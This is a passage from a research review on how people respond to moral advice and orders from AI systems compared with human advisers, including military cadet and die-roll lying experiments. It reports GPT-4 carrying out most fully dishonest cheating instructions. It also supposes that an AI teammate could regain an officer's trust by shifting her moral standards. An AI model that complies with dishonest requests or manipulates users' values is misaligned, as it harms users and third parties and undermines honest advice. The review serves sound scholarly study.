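The advisers described so far followed scripts or simple rules, and most gave brief recommendations. Language models can also generate arguments for a moral position. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes gave arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, although the questions differed only in wording.

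The researchers then showed each participant one of six of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Participants judged whether it was right to divert the trolley towards one person or, in another version, to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. The answer moved their judgements towards its conclusion in both versions, and in the bridge version it changed the majority view. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

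Again, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made also matched the advice they happened to receive. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both the adviser and its advice. People who remember advice well may be more likely to have found it persuasive.

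Later research suggests such influence has limits. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice had an effect similar to an expert's, but did not influence every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant, so horror at killing twelve people might protect the officer from a persuasive AI. People who feared being wrong were easier to influence, but this was not related to their trust in AI. If this holds more widely, people may follow an AI's moral advice out of self-doubt rather than trust in the AI.

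In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after a language model argued against it. No participants received the counterarguments from a human, so the arguments may have been just as persuasive from another source.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes last. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o before judging it again. One version argued from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and the other argued from consequences. Two weeks later, participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

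Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based version leaned more towards rules than the other group, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the other group leaned more towards consequences, by 0.98. Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk but were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73. Some people may have remembered their earlier answers, because the dilemmas were the same each time. But in a second experiment, with 274 people, the effects spread to questions the conversations had not covered. People who had talked to the rule-based version became more attached to rules than people who had not talked to an AI, and this was associated with less support for new policies such as compulsory organ donation.

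Automation bias cannot easily explain a change that lasts after the AI is gone. Participants seem to have been open to persuasion, and changing one's mind because of a good argument is reasonable. Less reassuringly, the two versions pushed people towards opposing principles, so their later moral views depended partly on which version they got. Lyu and colleagues did not warn participants about either version, so they did not test whether people would resist an adviser they had reason to distrust.

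An AI teammate that can argue for its recommendations might therefore regain the officer's trust by changing her standards instead of its behaviour. If she discussed strikes with it for several weeks and came to believe that destroying a launcher can justify killing twelve civilians, she would no longer see its recommendation as a violation and would rate its integrity higher.

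## Whether a machine adviser gets more deference than a human one

Before blaming automation for what people do with an AI's advice, researchers need to know what the same people would do with the same advice from a person. If a human analyst had recommended the strike on the apartment block, and the officer had asked the analyst for the next launcher an hour later, nobody would call that automation bias. People often change their minds on a colleague's advice, and they often keep working with colleagues whose morals they dislike.

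Researchers can test this by giving two groups identical advice, telling one group that it comes from an AI and the other that it comes from a human, and comparing how many people follow it. A third group should get no advice, because some people change their answer whenever they are asked again. For example, 100 officers in each group might decide about a strike and then decide again. If ten change their decision without advice, 40 after a human analyst's advice and 45 after an AI's, then the analyst's advice changed 30 decisions and attributing it to a machine changed only 5 more. If 40 had also changed their decision after the AI's advice, advice-taking or social influence in general would explain the result, with no additional effect from automation.

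Officers who defer equally to the AI and the human analyst might still be following both too readily. They might also follow them for different reasons that happen to balance, such as politeness towards the analyst and overestimating the AI's accuracy. Deferring more to the AI is not always a bias, because people should give more weight to a source they have good reason to think is more accurate.

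The comparison between machine and human advisers matters most for strong automation bias, which depends on the advice coming from a machine. It matters less for the weak form, because an officer who doesn't open the second screen after a trusted colleague tells her the building is empty makes much the same mistake as one who doesn't open it because the AI gave no warning.

### Three months with a robot or a human adviser

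*Robots in the moral loop* describes the most realistic version of this test. Sixty-two American military cadets, with an average age of 19, did command-and-control exercises for three months as part of a course. Each had an adviser who helped gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a Furhat robot, which has a humanlike head, and 21 a human adviser. They do not report whether software or a hidden person ran the robot.

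The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Their five options ranged from about 6 million deaths, with all the soldiers dying and all the civilians surviving, to about 4 million, with all the civilians dying and all the soldiers surviving. Cadets first chose alone. They chose again after their adviser sent a written message recommending that they minimise total deaths, and a third time after the adviser sent another recommending that they minimise civilian deaths.

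| | Robot adviser (41 cadets) | Human adviser (21 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice to minimise total deaths | 20 (48.8%) | 10 (47.6%) |
| Of these, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 (90%) | 10 (100%) |
| Median answer before any advice (1 = all soldiers die, 5 = all civilians die) | 2 | 2 |
| Median answer after advice to minimise total deaths | 3 | 3 |
| Median answer after advice to minimise civilian deaths | 2 | 1 |

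By the third answer, the first advice had almost no remaining effect. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer at first, 16 ended exactly where they had begun. The researchers describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change, but at least 13 of them had moved past their starting point in the direction of the second advice, since only one of the 62 cadets ended up more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start. Nineteen ended up less willing.

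The percentages for the robot and the human are nearly identical, but the groups were so small that this is weak evidence of equal influence. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 percentage points fewer changes with the robot to about 27 points more. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points in either direction, which would be important.

An equivalence test is the proper way to show that two effects are about the same, because it checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The researchers planned such a test, with 0.75 points on the five-point scale as the smallest difference that would matter, but they don't report its result. They report only ordinary tests, which found no significant difference between the robot and the human (p = 0.78 for the first shift). They correctly call the two effects statistically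 indistinguishable, but the results do not establish their further conclusion that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as people.

The experiment also had no group that answered again without advice, so nobody knows how much of the 48% was due to the advisers. Asking the same question twice suggests that a different answer might be welcome. The message about total deaths may have made some cadets look at the totals for the first time, and a printed reminder with no named source might have had the same effect.

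Another problem is that every cadet received the advice about total deaths first. Most had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the second message gave them a reason to return to that view. Six cadets who had not changed their position after the first message did so after the second, and every change at that stage favoured civilians. Cadets may have been accepting advice they found attractive, whoever it came from, rather than deferring to an adviser.

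The experiment's three months of shared work resemble the officer's situation more closely than a single laboratory session would. But the experiment had no comparison group that had only just met its adviser, so it cannot show whether those months made any difference. One cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was.

### The reasons the cadets gave

After each piece of advice, the researchers asked cadets to explain their answers. Two people then sorted the explanations into four themes, and one explanation could count towards several.

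| Theme of the explanation | Robot, after first advice | Robot, after second advice | Human, after first advice | Human, after second advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths overall | 49% | 22% | 43% | 38% |
| Protecting civilians | 34% | 59% | 29% | 52% |
| Soldiers' duty to take the risks | 15% | 29% | 14% | 29% |
| Trust or distrust of the adviser | 20% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The last row counts statements of distrust as well as trust, so it does not measure how many cadets trusted their adviser. Many of the statements about the robot were sceptical. One cadet called it "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice", which is close to the officer's view of her AI. One cadet with a human adviser called him an idiot, but none questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

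Few cadets in either group said they had simply done as the adviser recommended, and such statements never made up more than 8% of the explanations. This is some evidence against blind obedience, but people don't always know what influenced them, and a cadet who had deferred to the adviser could have given the adviser's reason as their own afterwards.

*Robots in the moral loop* concludes that the robot encouraged impersonal calculation, while the human adviser engaged cadets' feelings about people. The counts give this little support. After the first advice, 20 of 41 cadets with the robot mentioned total deaths, and a similar proportion, 9 of 21, did so with the human. After the second advice, cadets with the human adviser mentioned total deaths more often than those with the robot.

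The remarks suggest that people hold a machine's lack of moral understanding against it. Yet cadets with the robot changed their answers about as often as the others. Perhaps those who distrusted the robot ignored it, and the rest changed their answers often enough to offset this. Or perhaps some cadets distrusted the robot but still found its argument convincing.

### Aircraft identification at West Point

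Kahn collected many more decisions, though none were moral. The 236 West Point cadets had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten aircraft, and part of the picture was often obscured. In most rounds, a teammate then recommended an answer, and the cadet could keep or change their own.

The teammate was only a written message. It was described at random as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Its advice was also randomly right or wrong. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

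| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong advice from the AI (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after correct advice from the AI (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

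Calling the adviser an AI changed the switching rate by 0.4 percentage points among cadets and 1 point among the public, and neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% and 23%, about twice the rates behind these differences, so the gaps might also be twice as large, though still small. But differences between the kinds of adviser were significant in the full 2022 sample of about 9,000 adults, from which Kahn drew the younger group. The general public may therefore have a slight preference for algorithms that a smaller sample cannot detect.

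The cadets were better calibrated than the public. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after Kahn adjusted for skill in the practice rounds, knowledge of AI and other differences. Cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help here because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others.

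The finding that cadets were better calibrated compares two groups of people, not machine and human advisers. The figures for wrong advice cover only the rounds with an AI, so they do not show whether cadets would have resisted a mistaken human analyst just as well. Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but so might the three years between the surveys, when young people everywhere became much more familiar with AI.

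Kahn interprets the last row of the table as showing that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias, but the measure is too broad to show this. It counts every cadet who did not switch after correct advice, apparently including those who were already right. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with an AI adviser in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet as well as those in which it disagreed. Keeping a correct answer that the AI has just confirmed is not algorithm aversion. Kahn accepts that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

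### Advice to lie about a die roll

An experiment on lying comes closer to testing the effect of unethical advice, and it includes a no-advice group, which the cadets' dilemma lacked. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. A reported 1 was worth £0.50 and a reported 6 was worth £3, though only a randomly chosen tenth of participants received this money. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5.

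Most participants first read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to lie. Other people had written half of the texts, and GPT-J, a language model that is small and old by today's standards, had generated the rest. The researchers had trained the model further on the human advice. They screened both kinds of text for clarity and grammar, so participants read real AI output, but only good examples of it.

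Leib and colleagues set out three ways people might respond when they know whether advice comes from a human or an AI. People might follow a human more, because they dislike algorithms in ethical matters and because another person's advice is a better sign of what society accepts. They might follow the AI more, because it has learned from many people's writing and might better represent what most of them think. Or they might follow both equally, because either gives them a justification for taking the money.

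| Average reported roll | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to lie, source hidden | 4.60 | 4.59 |
| Advice to lie, source disclosed | 4.62 | 4.59 |
| Advice to be honest, source hidden | 4.01 | 3.93 |

People who read no advice reported 3.99 on average, so they already lied a little. Advice to lie more than doubled the amount by which reports exceeded the honest average, from about 0.5 to 1.1. Advice to be honest had no significant effect. (The figure for human advice with its source disclosed follows from the researchers' regression.)

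Only the row with a disclosed source tests deference to machines, because people cannot defer to an AI if they don't know that one is advising them. When the source was hidden, participants guessed it correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Telling them the source did not significantly change their reports, whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

These results are more informative than the cadets' because the sample is much larger. With the source hidden, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between human and AI advice to lie runs from about −0.29 to 0.28. This rules out a difference larger than about half the effect of the advice itself, which was 0.61. A smaller difference remains possible. After human advice to lie, 39% of people reported a 6, compared with 32% after AI advice, but this gap was not significant.

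However, participants may have wanted permission rather than guidance. They stood to earn more by lying, and only the advice to lie influenced them. Those who had read it also rated lying as more justifiable than those advised to be honest did (41 against 28 out of 100), and whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference. They gave an AI adviser about the same share of responsibility for their report as a human one (28 and 27 out of 100). Leib and colleagues warn that participants gave these ratings after the die roll, so they may have adjusted them to fit what they had done.

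The officer who refused the strike was not looking for permission to carry it out. The experiment applies better to a colleague who badly wants the launcher destroyed and would welcome anyone's approval. An AI's recommendation might satisfy that colleague just as well as an analyst's.

### Unethical orders from an AI supervisor

People are sometimes less likely to obey a machine than a person. Four experiments with 1,701 online participants tested this with orders to treat a single parent unfairly. In the first three, participants imagined being a human resources officer who had to cut an employee's salary by up to $5,000. After they proposed a cut, a supervisor told them to make it $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work. The supervisor was described as either a human specialist or an AI program, but the messages were scripted in both cases. Participants then made a final decision.

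The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the order:

adherence = (final cut − first cut) ÷ (ordered cut − first cut)

Adherence scores run from 0, if the participant ignored the order, to 1, if they obeyed it fully. At the average adherence in the first experiment, someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would raise it to about $1,760 under the AI and $1,980 under the human.

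| Experiment | AI supervisor | Human supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Salary cut, written order (491 people) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Salary cut, spoken order (443 people) | 0.27, with or without the ability to feel emotions | 0.37 |
| Salary cut, spoken order (447 people) | 0.27 | 0.42 if empathetic and thoughtful, 0.26 if not |
| Bonus for a partner (320 people) | 0.29 | 0.40 |

In the last experiment, participants believed they were setting a real partner's bonus. A human or AI supervisor told them to give only 8 cents because single parents of young children are often tired. Participants still obeyed the AI less than the human. The researchers had invented the partner's profile, and everyone later received the same bonus.

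The differences between AI and human supervisors were statistically significant except when the human lacked empathy and foresight, but they were fairly small, mostly between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. Participants still moved about a quarter of the way towards the AI's order, but the study had no comparison group that received no order, so some of that movement could have had another cause.

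The researchers favour the explanation that people give less weight to an AI's instructions because they see less of a mind in it, meaning less ability to feel and to think ahead. The results support this only in part. People saw more of a mind in the AI that could supposedly feel emotions than in the simpler one, but obeyed it no more. In support of the explanation, they obeyed a human who lacked empathy and foresight no more than they obeyed an AI, so the higher obedience went only to a human boss with those qualities.

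Participants may also have assumed that a human boss had met the employee and knew something that justified the cut. The researchers raise this possibility and could not rule it out. If so, participants were taking into account what they thought each supervisor knew, which is a reasonable way to treat instructions, even though the stated reason for this instruction was discriminatory.

### When algorithm aversion wins

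People object to algorithms making moral decisions more in principle than in practice. Leib and colleagues cite research in which people accepted algorithms for numerical estimates or directions but were reluctant to use them for parole decisions and dilemmas about sacrificing lives. Much of that work asked about hypothetical preferences, and the aversion disappeared in the die-roll experiment, where people acted on the advice. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint with a similar pattern, in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements similarly in response to both.

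The orders to cut a single parent's pay are an exception, and one explanation may be that the reason given was poor. When the reason is as weak as "single parents miss more work", obedience depends more on the authority of whoever gives the order, and people may grant an AI less authority. A recommendation to minimise total deaths comes with a reason that is equally good from a robot or a person. Another possible explanation is that cutting the salary hurt someone else and earned the participant nothing. The die-roll advice also had a poor reason behind it, but participants stood to earn money by following it.

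On this account, aversion should be strongest when an AI tells people to harm someone, offers no convincing argument, and they have no reason of their own to want the harm. This fits *Black Box Warfare*, which found that aversion to a targeting AI was strongest when collateral damage was high and that explanations reduced it. The account is still a guess, because the experiments behind it differ in many other ways, including whether the participants were soldiers, gamblers or people imagining themselves as managers.

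There is little evidence that people generally defer to machines more than to other people. The clearest exception is Klingbeil and colleagues' game, in which advice labelled as coming from an AI changed many people's choices but a human expert's advice did not. Holbrook and colleagues' experiment with the randomly disagreeing robot had no human partner for comparison, so it cannot show whether participants deferred to the robot more often than they would have to a confident stranger.

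A machine may still have a narrower advantage, because people may be slower to discount its advice because of bad morals. Krügel and colleagues found that people ignored a convicted criminal's advice but followed the advice of an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. In the Air Force trust games, participants lent more to the robot than to the human after a violation. But both results are uncertain, and Kox and colleagues found similar ratings for a robot and a soldier who had knowingly led participants into danger.

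That narrower effect is the one that matters for the officer, and the comparisons with human advisers in this section barely test it, because the cadets' advisers, the aircraft analysts and the writers of the die-roll advice all began with a clean record. The officer's return to the AI needs an explanation specific to machines if people would shun a human analyst who had recommended killing twelve civilians but keep using the AI, and not if they would also go back to the analyst for being good at finding launchers.

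## Whether people use the AI to excuse themselves

An officer who is commended for approving the strike on the apartment block has reason to be glad of the AI, because it helped her earn the commendation and she can shift some of the blame for the twelve deaths onto it. If people keep trusting an unethical AI because doing so protects them, they should welcome its wrongdoing when they gain from it and blame it when somebody objects. Researchers have tested both predictions, but they rarely asked participants whether they trusted the AI.

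### Profiting from an unfair algorithm

*Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports online experiments testing whether a person who oversees a machine corrects its unethical decisions. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) describes the game used in these experiments. Player A starts with 10 units, and Player B decides how many to take. In some versions, an algorithm also names an amount, and the lower of the two amounts counts. In those versions, either Player B or the algorithm goes first, and the other acts as a check.

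Suppose Player B would take 5 units if she played alone, and the algorithm has just returned a demand of 8. The lower amount counts, so she can still take 5. But participants who knew that the algorithm would not limit what they could take asked for more than people did without an algorithm, taking advantage of its bad decisions instead of correcting them.

When participants decided first and the algorithm checked their decisions, its presence did not change how much they asked for, so this design prevented the extra greed without making people more generous. They made similar decisions when another person did the checking. Krügel and colleagues therefore favour systems in which the person decides and the machine corrects. In the officer's unit, she would propose each strike and the AI could only object, so she could never point to its recommendation as a reason for striking.

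The result fits the idea of an excuse, since a player who takes 7 can tell herself that the algorithm demanded 8. But she might also take the demand as a sign that large amounts are normal in this game, or simply have a high number in mind when she chooses. Ostermaier and colleagues describe no comparison in which another person makes the first demand and Player B corrects it. People might exploit a greedy person's demand just as readily.

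### Whether gain improves people's opinion of an AI

Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, tested whether benefiting from a decision changes how people judge whoever made it. In three experiments with 1,880 people, participants judged financial decisions by an AI or a human that helped them, harmed them or did not affect them. They rated an unfair decision-maker as fairer and more moral when the decision benefited them than when it benefited someone else. In the third experiment, they preferred an unfair decision-maker who helped them to a fair one who cost them money.

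This is good evidence for the first prediction. An officer with a commendation should think better of the AI's principles than an officer in another unit who only reads about the strike. However, the bias was weaker for an AI than for a human, apparently because participants liked the AI less and thought it had less of a mind. The same commendation should therefore improve the officer's opinion of a human analyst more than her opinion of an AI.

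The bias is also a poor explanation for Textor and colleagues' focus groups, because it affects a different kind of trust. Gain made people think better of a decision-maker's morals, which should protect moral trust, but the trust that survived in the focus groups looks more like performance trust.

### Telling an AI to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who gave instructions to an AI. The officer's situation is the reverse, since the AI recommends and she approves. The study is still relevant to the second prediction, because people who tell a machine to cheat may feel less dishonest than if they had cheated themselves.

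Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned more for higher reports, from 1 cent for a 1 to 6 cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine, in one of three ways, to report for them. In the first experiment, with 597 people, those in the machine groups had to delegate. In the second, with 801 people, they could choose, and about half delegated. The rates of honesty were nearly the same in both experiments.

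| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

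The last figure needs careful interpretation because the dial had seven settings, and if only the accuracy end counted as honest, someone who chose at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. But participants did not choose at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, far more than chance would produce. Others may have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as a lie. A vague instruction could protect their view of themselves in this way, because they never have to say which rolls the machine should misreport.

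How vague the instructions are seems to matter more than whether they go to a machine. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both an AI and a human agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more than the human. In a version about tax, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. A commander who tells a human analyst to "get results" can avoid mentioning civilians just as easily as one who sets a dial on a machine, although such controls are more common with machines.

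Human agents were more likely to refuse. They carried out 42% of fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, compared with 93% for GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The machines' compliance fell most when the user's message explicitly forbade false reports. If an analyst refuses to ignore civilians, the commander must either give up the plan or state it openly, but an AI that complies lets him keep his instruction vague.

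It is unclear whether participants felt less guilty. Köbis and colleagues measured several moral emotions but found no clear interpretation of the results. The pattern of cheating is what we would expect from people who want an excuse, but the researchers did not show that relief from guilt caused it.

### How onlookers punish someone who followed advice

An excuse is more useful if other people accept it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether they do, using real money, in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice, from a person or from GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous choice.

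A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. For each choice, an evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took 3 from the person who made the choice. The table shows the average number of points evaluators spent to punish the selfish choice.

| Advice before the selfish choice | From an AI | From a human |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
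| To be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Evaluators spent 5.41 points on punishment when the person had received no advice. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, which saved the person only about 3 points, or 13 pence. Ignoring generous advice increased the punishment.

The AI adviser served as an excuse as well as the human adviser did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them after selfish advice runs from −0.34 to 0.30 points, which rules out a difference of more than about a third of the advice's effect. When a person had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 38% of the responsibility to a human adviser or 36% to an AI adviser, and the rest to the decision-maker. This difference was barely statistically significant, and Leib and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance.

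Some features of the experiment may have hidden a larger difference. Evaluators could punish only the person who chose, so they may have paid little attention to the adviser. They also knew what the adviser recommended but never read the advice itself, and about a quarter of them never punished anyone.

If these results apply to an inquiry into the strike, the officer would face somewhat less punishment because the AI had recommended the strike, but no less than if a human analyst had recommended it. If the AI had recommended holding fire and she fired anyway, its advice would count against her. Leniency might be right, because someone who was persuaded to do wrong can deserve less blame than someone who thought of it alone. Onlookers' leniency gives her a motive to mention the recommendation, but it is not evidence that she invented her reasons for following it.

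### More responsibility for the person beside an AI

Research on teams gives less support to the prediction about blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report four studies with 1,801 people who read about a two-member team at a bank. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI or a second person. An audit then found the team responsible for a fault, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without identifying which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

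Participants held the person more responsible when the other team member was an AI, even when they imagined being that person. In the first study, they put their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when working with an AI and 41 with a colleague. In the third, where the team had approved loans that customers could not repay, the figures were 59 and 48.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less free to choose because it works within limits that others have set. In their second study, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 points by which an AI partner raised the person's share of responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to match.

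A simpler possibility is that some participants think software cannot be responsible for anything. If 70 people out of 100 split the responsibility evenly and the other 30 gave all of it to the person, the person would get an average of 65, with a standard deviation of 22.9. In one part of the second study, observers gave the person beside an AI an average of 65, with a standard deviation of 22.7. Many other patterns would produce the same figures, but the match shows that the effect could come from a minority. Such a minority would be unsurprising, since many people in Starr and colleagues' mining study rejected the idea of blaming a robot.

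Nyilasy and colleagues present the result as strong enough to overcome people's tendency to protect themselves. That goes too far, because accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan has no consequences. They also did not preregister the four studies, which were all about the same kind of bank team.

People who made decisions themselves did not show the same effect. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), participants decided jointly with a person or a machine how to divide money with someone else. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt. Participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone simulation likewise felt no more responsible with an AI expert than with a human one. It is therefore unclear whether an AI partner makes people accept more responsibility outside written scenarios, but none of this research found that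 people shifted more responsibility onto an AI than onto a person.

Salatino and colleagues found that cadets felt less responsible when an AI helped them than when they decided without one. A human adviser might have reduced their sense of responsibility just as much, so this result isn't necessarily an exception.

### Blaming an AI for one's own conduct

In three preregistered studies with 1,259 people, Dong and Bocian (2023, *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that people hold an AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's.

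In the second study, 587 participants imagined that either they or a stranger called Riley had $10 to share with an anonymous partner. In the selfish version, the person kept $8 after consulting Delphi, a real AI system that gives moral verdicts. A change as small as a capital letter could alter Delphi's verdict, so the researchers could show participants real answers that called the same split either ethical or unethical. Participants then judged the person from −50 (very bad, or deserving a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, or deserving a lot of praise).

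| Delphi's verdict on keeping $8 | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants judged themselves more leniently than they judged Riley when the AI had approved of the selfish split, and more harshly when it had not. An AI's approval can evidently help people excuse themselves, and its disapproval may remove that excuse.

Dong and Bocian did not ask participants how responsible Delphi was, though. They inferred that participants had shifted responsibility to Delphi because the participants' leniency depended on its approval. Another explanation is that people know their own motives better than Riley's. A participant can imagine asking Delphi sincerely and believing the answer, but suspect that Riley asked only to have an excuse.

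The first study came a little closer to measuring responsibility. Its 391 participants imagined that a Tesla had hit a pedestrian after its owner chose an "Assertive" driving style. They rated the car's agency, for example how well it could feel what was happening around it, at 3.9 out of 7 when they were the owner and 3.5 when someone else was. They also judged themselves less harshly, but by only 3.4 points on the 100-point scale. The analysis seems to treat each participant's two judgements as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In a simple comparison of the averages, the 3.4-point gap could be due to chance. The same problem matters less in the Delphi study, where the gap after the AI's approval was much larger.

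### Why the two results are compatible

Dong and Bocian compared judgements of oneself with judgements of others, always with an AI involved. Nyilasy and colleagues mainly compared an AI partner with a human one. Their fourth study made both comparisons at once, with 601 people who imagined either themselves or someone called Jo on the bank team.

| Responsibility given to the person | AI partner | Human partner |
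|---|---|---|
| Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Difference | 8.5 | 9.8 |

People gave themselves less responsibility than they gave Jo, as Dong and Bocian would expect. They also gave the person, whether Jo or themselves, more responsibility for work with an AI than for work with another person. The two effects are about the same size, so people who imagine working with an AI take roughly as much responsibility as observers give Jo when Jo works with another person.

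In the bottom row, people favoured themselves by about as much with a human partner as with an AI, and the difference between 8.5 and 9.8 was far from significant. On this evidence, people do excuse themselves, but working with an AI doesn't make them do it more. Dong and Bocian's studies had no human adviser, so the leniency they found may be something people would show with any partner they could share the blame with.

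The bank's AI had not labelled discrimination acceptable, whereas Delphi had explicitly approved of the selfish choice. A recommendation to strike is more like Delphi's approval, and gives the officer something definite to cite. She might therefore excuse herself more than the bank studies suggest, though perhaps no more than she would after the same recommendation from an analyst.

### Exploiting an AI without trusting it

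Two officers might approve the same strike on the AI's recommendation. One believes the AI weighs civilian lives well. The other thinks it gives them little weight, but she wants a commendation and knows that having its recommendation on file will look good. Both rely on the AI, but only the first has moral trust in it.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with a human or an AI partner. Participants trusted the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but were less inclined to cooperate with it in return. Exploiting an AI is therefore not a sign of either high or low trust in it.

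Sometimes people want an agent because it is unethical. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. They presumably expected the agent to lie for them and make them more money. If so, the agent's dishonesty raised their performance trust in it. Choosing an agent this way involves no rationalisation, because a participant can admit to herself that the agent is a liar and choose it for that reason.

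People who profited from an agent also did not necessarily want to keep it. After they had done the die-roll or tax task themselves and delegated it to both kinds of agent, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. If people had to keep defending an agent that had helped them do wrong, we might expect more of them to want to use it again. But the tasks were short and the sums small, so they had little to defend.

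Someone who uses an AI as an excuse could still have a reason to praise its abilities. An inquiry would be unlikely to excuse the officer for following a system she knew was unreliable, so she has a motive to insist that it was usually right. Dong and Bocian's car owners may have done something similar when they rated the car as more aware of its surroundings after their own accident, since a car that can sense a pedestrian can share the blame for hitting one. This motive is the most promising link between self-excuse and the pattern in the focus groups, because it could protect an AI's reputation for competence without improving its reputation for ethics.

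But a person can also offer that defence without believing it. The Canadian judges and lawyers who doubted the software that predicts reoffending could do this. Someone who uses an AI as an excuse needs other people to trust it, even if she doesn't.

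## How an experiment could tell the explanations apart

No published experiment seems able to decide between the four explanations of continued trust, and few researchers have worked on the question. For their 2026 review, Kargarnovin and colleagues gathered 104 studies of human-AI teams and classified each by its main subject. Performance was the main subject of 24 studies, trust of 15, and ethics of five, the fewest of any subject.

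The review's discussion of ethics covers five studies, but they provide less evidence than five independent studies would. Textor and colleagues' paper, Schelble and colleagues' paper and *Towards Ethical AI* may share participants. The fourth study is Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone simulation, in which the AI never gave clearly bad advice. The fifth simulated pandemic triage and compared ways of dividing the decisions between people and an AI. The review covers some relevant work under other subjects, such as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with an AI that lied. Kargarnovin and colleagues left out preprints and anything published after August 2025, and did not rate the quality of the studies because the methods varied too much for a single standard.

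### What existing designs leave open

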